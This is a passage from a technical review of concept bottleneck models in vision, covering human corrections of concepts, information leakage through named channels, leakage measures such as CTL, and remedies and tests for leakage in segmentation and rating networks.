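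Corrections also take time. Skirzyński and colleagues measured this with pictures of completed Sudoku boards, which a model had to accept or reject using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The model passed uncertain boards to a person and had to be right on 99% of the rest. With hard-to-read digits, the standard bottleneck model handled 59% of boards alone. It handled 71% when a person could check up to three concepts on each uncertain board, and 89% when the person could check all 27. After subtracting the share of concepts the person had to check, the saving in work was 67% in both cases, so the additional checks took about as much effort as they saved.

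A correction can be more useful if it also changes related concepts. Park (2026) points out in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that this never happens in standard models. Park's model assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden types, each with its own concept probabilities. Suppose an image is equally likely to show a duck-like or a sparrow-like bird. Webbed feet have a probability of 90% in the duck-like type and 10% in the sparrow-like type, and a flat bill has probabilities of 80% and 20%. The model gives a flat bill a probability of 50%. If a user confirms the webbed feet, the duck-like type becomes 90% likely, and the probability of a flat bill rises to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. Park reports that corrections were more effective in this model than in any other model compared, on all four datasets tested, including CUB.

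When a model misclassifies an image, the natural concepts to suppress are those that are active but absent from the image. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates a user who suppresses one such concept on misclassified images. This corrected the prediction on 19% more images for the paper's model than for the label-free model. Suppressing random concepts barely changed the model's confidence, so the corrections are unlikely to have come from lowering just any concept's value.

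### Corrections made by people

Programs made all these corrections, and most had access to the correct values. Alshami and colleagues describe tests that set every concept to its true value as idealised. Results are weaker when people edit the concepts.

In Bogani and colleagues' study of emails and sparrows, participants who could edit concepts made an average of about seven edits over ten emails and ten over ten birds. On emails, they were right 82% of the time when they had made an edit and 83% when they had not. On sparrows, they were right 88% of the time with an edit and 79% without, a clear difference. But participants chose when to edit, and may have done so for the birds whose features were easiest to see and judge.

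The doctors in the study by Furby and colleagues made 93 edits to the signs of skin disease. The researchers classified 48 of these as attempts to correct an error and the other 45 as adjustments or experiments to see how the model would react. Only 14 edits changed the model's diagnosis. The edited signs were mostly at least as accurate as the model's own, but the diagnoses generally didn't improve. In the Blackjack experiment, edits tended to make the accurate model's advice worse and helped only with the less accurate model. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models weigh concepts differently from people, so the values a person chooses to correct are often not the ones that determine the output.

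## Whether the prediction uses only what the names describe

Perfect corrections made some of the cartoon-robot models less accurate, probably because of leakage, in which channels pass on information that their names don't cover. When a network depends on such information, someone who reads its channels doesn't see everything that determines the output, even though every channel has a name and nothing bypasses the layer.

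### The missing premise

Losch and colleagues inserted their layer to ensure that "all downstream results are based on these semantics only". Marcos and colleagues write that a bottleneck like SIAM's ensures that "the explanation contains all the information being used to produce the result". The reasoning behind both claims has this form:

1. Everything the output uses passes through the channels.
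2. Each channel carries its named concept.
3. Therefore, the output rests on those concepts.

The networks are built so that everything passes through the channels, and the alignment tests show that many channels carry something close to their concepts. This doesn't establish that the prediction uses only what the channels' names describe, because a channel can carry other information along with its concept.

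Suppose the car-wheel channel is above 3 on every car wheel and below 0 everywhere else, so it detects wheels perfectly. It might still be about −1 on road and −3 on pavement. Someone reading the channel would see "no wheel" in both places, but the downstream layers could use the difference to tell road from pavement.

The argument therefore also assumes that the channels carry nothing else the downstream layers can use. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this assumption using two terms from information theory. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about the thing it represents, and minimal if it contains only that information. A loss on concept labels rewards sufficiency but doesn't penalise extra information.

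### Street scenes from irrelevant concepts

One experiment on the segmentation network bears on the missing premise. Losch and colleagues placed the bottleneck after PSPNet's pyramid module and filled it with 6 to 86 concepts that they considered relevant to street scenes. For comparison, they also tried concepts drawn at random from the other 291 in Broden+, which include parts of furniture and animals. If the output depended only on what the names describe, the irrelevant concepts should have been nearly useless.

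The relevant concepts gave higher pixel accuracy, especially in sets of fewer than about 60, but the difference was negligible at 86 concepts. Losch and colleagues suggest that a set of this size is overcomplete, meaning it has more concepts than the task needs. That may be true of the detectors, but the result is a problem for the claim that the prediction uses only what the names describe. Concepts that rarely occur in streets can be enough for labelling streets only if their channels carry information about something other than those concepts.

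The result has some weaknesses as evidence. Pixel accuracy can hide large losses on small classes, as it did for the network with 36 concepts, and Losch and colleagues don't report mIoU for this comparison. The "irrelevant" concepts are only those left over, so some may occur in streets.

Irrelevant detectors can work because each one is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 features. With as many independent sums as features, one could recover the features exactly, whatever the detectors were named. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a related proof for classifiers. If classes are linearly separable in an image representation with d dimensions, they will very probably stay separable when described by enough random concept directions, and the number needed grows in proportion to d. The proof doesn't cover this case, because 86 detectors are far fewer than 4,096 features. But 86 may still be enough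 for the street network, since it has to distinguish only 19 classes and its features probably overlap a lot.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, ran a cleaner version of the experiment with concepts that had no meaning at all. The task was to tell whether a handwritten 0, 1, 6 or 7 was even. Each concept was a random plane through the space of pixel values, and its label was "true" for the images on one side. One network learned to predict these labels, and a second learned to predict evenness from the first network's probabilities. For comparison, they trained a similar network on plain yes-or-no values. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

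| Random concepts | From yes-or-no values | From probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 50 | 78.2 | 89.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A similar network given the pixels scored 99%. The graded values of 100 meaningless concepts recover most of that accuracy, so a bottleneck's high accuracy is not evidence that its concepts matter to the task. Even the yes-or-no values reach 78%, so making the channels binary would not fully solve this problem.

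### The softmax experiment

Losch and colleagues also trained the 70-channel bottleneck after the pyramid module with a softmax on its output, so that the downstream layers received concept probabilities instead of raw values. The mIoU fell from 74.7 to 43.0. This suggests that the raw values carry information that the concept probabilities don't, and that the network relies on it.

However, applying a softmax to the part channels and another to the material channels removes only the common level of each group, reducing 70 free numbers to 68. Taking logarithms of the probabilities recovers everything else. Either those two common levels matter a lot, or the probabilities are harder for the downstream layers to use.

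The common level could matter for a reason other than leakage. On an empty stretch of road, the softmax still has to divide 100% among the 59 parts, even though none is present. Raw values can all be low, and the downstream layers might use this to detect that no part is present. This is information about the concepts, and losing it would hurt the segmentation.

The change of scale could also explain the drop. Suppose the strongest part channel has the value 4 at two positions, and the eyebrow channel has −3 at one and −5 at the other. The raw eyebrow values differ by 2, but after the softmax both are below 0.001. The downstream layers would need very large weights to use the remaining difference, and training may not find them.

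Mahinpei and colleagues saw a smaller drop of this kind. In a toy problem with two features and three concepts, a network using the true concepts was 74.5% accurate, while one using the raw predicted values was 95.9% accurate. Squeezing the predictions between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid lowered accuracy to 89.5%. A sigmoid is reversible, so in principle it destroys no information, and they attribute the drop to a harder optimisation problem. Leakage remained, since 89.5% is well above what the true concepts allow.

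The unsupervised bottleneck also used a softmax during training and kept almost all the accuracy at the same position, so a softmax doesn't always make the downstream layers hard to train. But its channels could adapt to the softmax, unlike the frozen concept detectors, so we can't tell from the 43.0 whether the named channels leak. Giving the downstream layers the logarithms of the probabilities would help answer this, because it removes the common levels but restores the scale. A score near 74.7 would mean that scale was the problem.

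### Room for unnamed information

The unsupervised bottleneck also shows that segmentation needs little information at each position. Placed after the pyramid module, it nearly matched the original PSPNet while selecting just one of 40 channels per position, a choice that carries at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits.

The named bottleneck has 70 graded values at each position, which take up 1,120 bits when stored as 16-bit numbers. Even if every channel had only two distinguishable levels, the layer could carry 70 bits, about 13 times the 5.3 bits of unnamed information considered here. To carry those 5.3 bits, each channel would need to add less than 0.08 bits on average, provided the channels didn't repeat one another. No alignment test based on thresholds would detect so small an addition.

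This calculation shows ample room for leakage, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. Nobody trained the frozen detectors to encode street-scene information in their spare capacity, and the named bottleneck's score of 74.7 suggests that the downstream layers can't recover everything they need.

### Frozen detectors and detectors shaped by the task

In SIAM, errors in the predicted rating change the attribute detectors during training, so a map can come to carry information about beauty that is unrelated to its attribute. ScenarioNet's last training stage could have a similar effect. Losch and colleagues avoided this in their segmentation network by freezing the detectors before training on street scenes.

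Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured how much this choice matters. They used the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues, but gave each model only one of the ten signs, such as bone spurs. They compared it with a model that received the true value of that sign. If a channel carries only its sign, the bottleneck model shouldn't do much better than the model with the true value. These are the errors in the predicted severity grade (RMSE):

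| Model | One sign | All ten signs |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Detectors and downstream part trained together | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Detectors trained first, then frozen | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Downstream part trained on true values | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |

With joint training, the model graded severity nearly as well from one sign as from ten, so the channel named for that sign must have carried much of the severity grade itself. The models with frozen detectors stayed close to the true-value model, and Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that training did not reward these detectors for learning the grade.

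However, leakage can occur even without an incentive. Mahinpei and colleagues trained detectors for "is a 4" and "is a 5", froze them, and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the detectors' two probabilities. The second network's images contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always absent and its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

A detector's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so two images that are both clearly not a 4 can get different probabilities. In this experiment, the "4" probability had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

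The street-scene detectors were trained in the same order, and most of their 70 concepts are absent at most positions. The eyebrow channel, for example, still has one value on a wall and another on a tree. Freezing the channel prevents the Cityscapes loss from adding information to it, but doesn't remove the information it already carries.

SIAM's training both allows and encourages its maps to carry information beyond the attributes they are named for. Each map has 121 values, and the attribute label constrains only their average. Training could raise some values and lower others without changing the average, and the template would then produce a different rating because it weights each position differently.

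Joint training improved both SIAM's ratings and its attribute precision, and Marcos and colleagues take the higher precision as a sign that the maps are still interpretable. Better attributes may well explain part of the improvement in ratings, but precision only measures whether a map carries its attribute, so it can't rule out leakage of other information.

The sentence bottleneck of Bucher and colleagues differs because it passes on words, which can't vary by small hidden amounts. But its question generator learned from errors on the final task, so its choice of question could hint at the final answer. A reader can at least see the question, but may not recognize it as a hint.

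### Missing concepts

Leakage helps a network most when its concept list is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with the task of predicting whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. Their jointly trained bottleneck had only two concepts, "the first is positive" and "the second is positive". When exactly one of these is true, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the third number, so even perfect values for both concepts allow at most 75% accuracy.

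The model's accuracy was above 90%. Its two channels carried information about the third number. Each could be used to predict whether that number was positive with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a spare channel for the missing concept didn't help, because the spare channel didn't reliably learn the concept and the named channels still carried information about it.

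The street-scene list has a similar gap for traffic signs, yet PSPNet lost only 0.2 points of mIoU with the bottleneck after stage 4. If traffic signs had fallen from an IoU of 76% to zero, the mean over 19 classes would have dropped by 4 points. Unless other classes improved by as much, the network must still have labelled most signs correctly. The scores don't show whether it recognised them from metal, plastic and their surroundings, which would be a legitimate use of the named channels, or from leaked information.

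### Measuring leakage

The most developed measures come from Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what a channel reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals. For channel ĉᵢ, true concept cᵢ and label y, it is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to specify it. I is mutual information, which is how much knowing the channel or concept reduces that number. If the label has two equally likely values, H(y) is 1 bit. If the true concept provides 0.2 bits about the label and the channel provides 0.5, the score is 0.3. A second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), makes the same comparison for the information two channels carry about each other.

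Both scores were close to zero for models that passed on only yes-or-no concept values, as they should be. Parisini and colleagues also compared the scores with the accuracy that models lost to leakage when every concept was corrected. Across eight datasets, the correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. An older measure did worse on most datasets and was well above zero even for the yes-or-no models.

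Their experiments also show why concept accuracy is a poor test. Two models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes both had 100% concept and task accuracy, and differed only in how much weight training gave to the concept labels. When every concept was corrected, the model with the larger weight lost no accuracy, but the other scored 67 percentage points below what its downstream part could achieve when trained on true concepts.

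Putting more weight on the concept labels reduced leakage but never eliminated it. This helped least in models that, like the street-scene bottleneck, pass on raw values instead of probabilities.

Per-channel scores can miss information that is spread across many channels. If 70 channels each carried a different seventieth of the information about the label, they could determine it completely, with an average CTL of only about 0.014. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a measure that considers channels together. It compares two linear classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and one on the predicted concepts, by how well they predict the label as concepts are added. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure, based on information theory and tested mainly on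 synthetic data. Its stability depended on the type of classifier used to estimate it.

Interpreting a low score also requires knowing the architecture. Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL for four kinds of model on their cartoon robots, using one training run each. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, an energy-based model, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its channels don't explain the output even though they don't leak.

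### Ways to reduce it

The simplest remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no values. In comparisons by Park, this lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on CUB, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Park's own model, which also passes on yes-or-no values but learns which concepts occur together, was more accurate than the version with probabilities on all three datasets, scoring 72.4% on CUB compared with 67.5%. Removing the graded values therefore need not reduce accuracy much. The effect on segmentation is less clear, because nobody has reported the result for the named channels.

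*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* keeps graded values but penalizes information about the image and rewards information about the label. The paper reports less leakage and higher class accuracy across six kinds of concept model and three datasets. It also concludes that leakage harms the use of concepts far more than their detection, which agrees with the 3D-shape result.

*Concept Flow Models* splits the classification into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. Random concepts could then replace meaningful ones only if there were enough of them at every branching point, so a tree with m branching points would need about m times as many.

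### In defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck has to be inaccurate. A partial explanation of an accurate model may be more useful than an equally partial explanation of an inaccurate one.

The main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed channels. Espinosa Zarlenga trained it with an extra loss that measures the error in predicting the species when all 22 concepts are set to their true values. The comparison model is a strict bottleneck with the same 22 concepts.

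| | Strict bottleneck | With 500 unnamed channels |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept detection (AUC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

Correcting concepts also helped the leaky model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five channels with the largest weights for each species. Two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

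This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts much as a strict one does. It doesn't show how much the other 500 channels contribute in total, since many small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The accuracy gap of almost 26 points suggests that they contribute a lot. By the definition used here, the model isn't a semantic bottleneck, and we can't use its named concepts to make claims about everything the output uses.

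Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out, and if information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that these two conditions don't make corrections safe. They construct cases that meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, but where correcting a concept increases the error by any chosen amount.

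A correction can fail because it changes the concept but leaves the extra information as it was. Suppose a street network had learned that a high "skin" value together with a certain leaked pattern means a construction beacon. Correcting "skin" to low would produce a combination absent from the downstream layers' training, and they might give the beacon any label.

Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept. Verghese and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably prevent harm in the more realistic case, when someone corrects only a few. They added a second loss that penalises any intermediate correction that increases the error, and report that the two losses together made harmful corrections much rarer and less damaging without reducing accuracy.

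For the street-scene network, the defence works for some uses but not others. A high "skin" value can still be a clue to an error, but an engineer can't infer from the lack of a "stripes" channel that the network ignored a beacon's stripes. Any claim that the network did not use something depends on the missing premise that the prediction uses only what the names describe.

### Tests the early networks still lack

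Neither Losch and colleagues' journal version nor Marcos and colleagues' SIAM paper includes a direct test for leakage. Most measures of leakage appeared later, but several tests would need few or no new labels.

The 100 street images with hand-drawn part labels could be used to compare true and predicted concepts. One small classifier would predict the Cityscapes class from the part labels around a position, and another would predict it from the matching channels. If the second classifier did much better, the channels would have to contain information that the part labels don't. Running the same test on materials would first require labeling them.

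Another test would convert each of the 70 channels to a yes or no at its best threshold and retrain the downstream layers. A large fall in mIoU would show that the network depends on the graded values, though some of these could legitimately express how much of a part is visible. Repeating the test with irrelevant concepts would show how much of the remaining mIoU depends on the choice of concepts.

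For SIAM, the single-sign test from the knee X-rays would be enough to start with. Someone could retrain the model on the same photographs with only one attribute, such as "glass". If the rating error stayed close to the full model's 1.01, the glass map would have to contain far more than information about glass.
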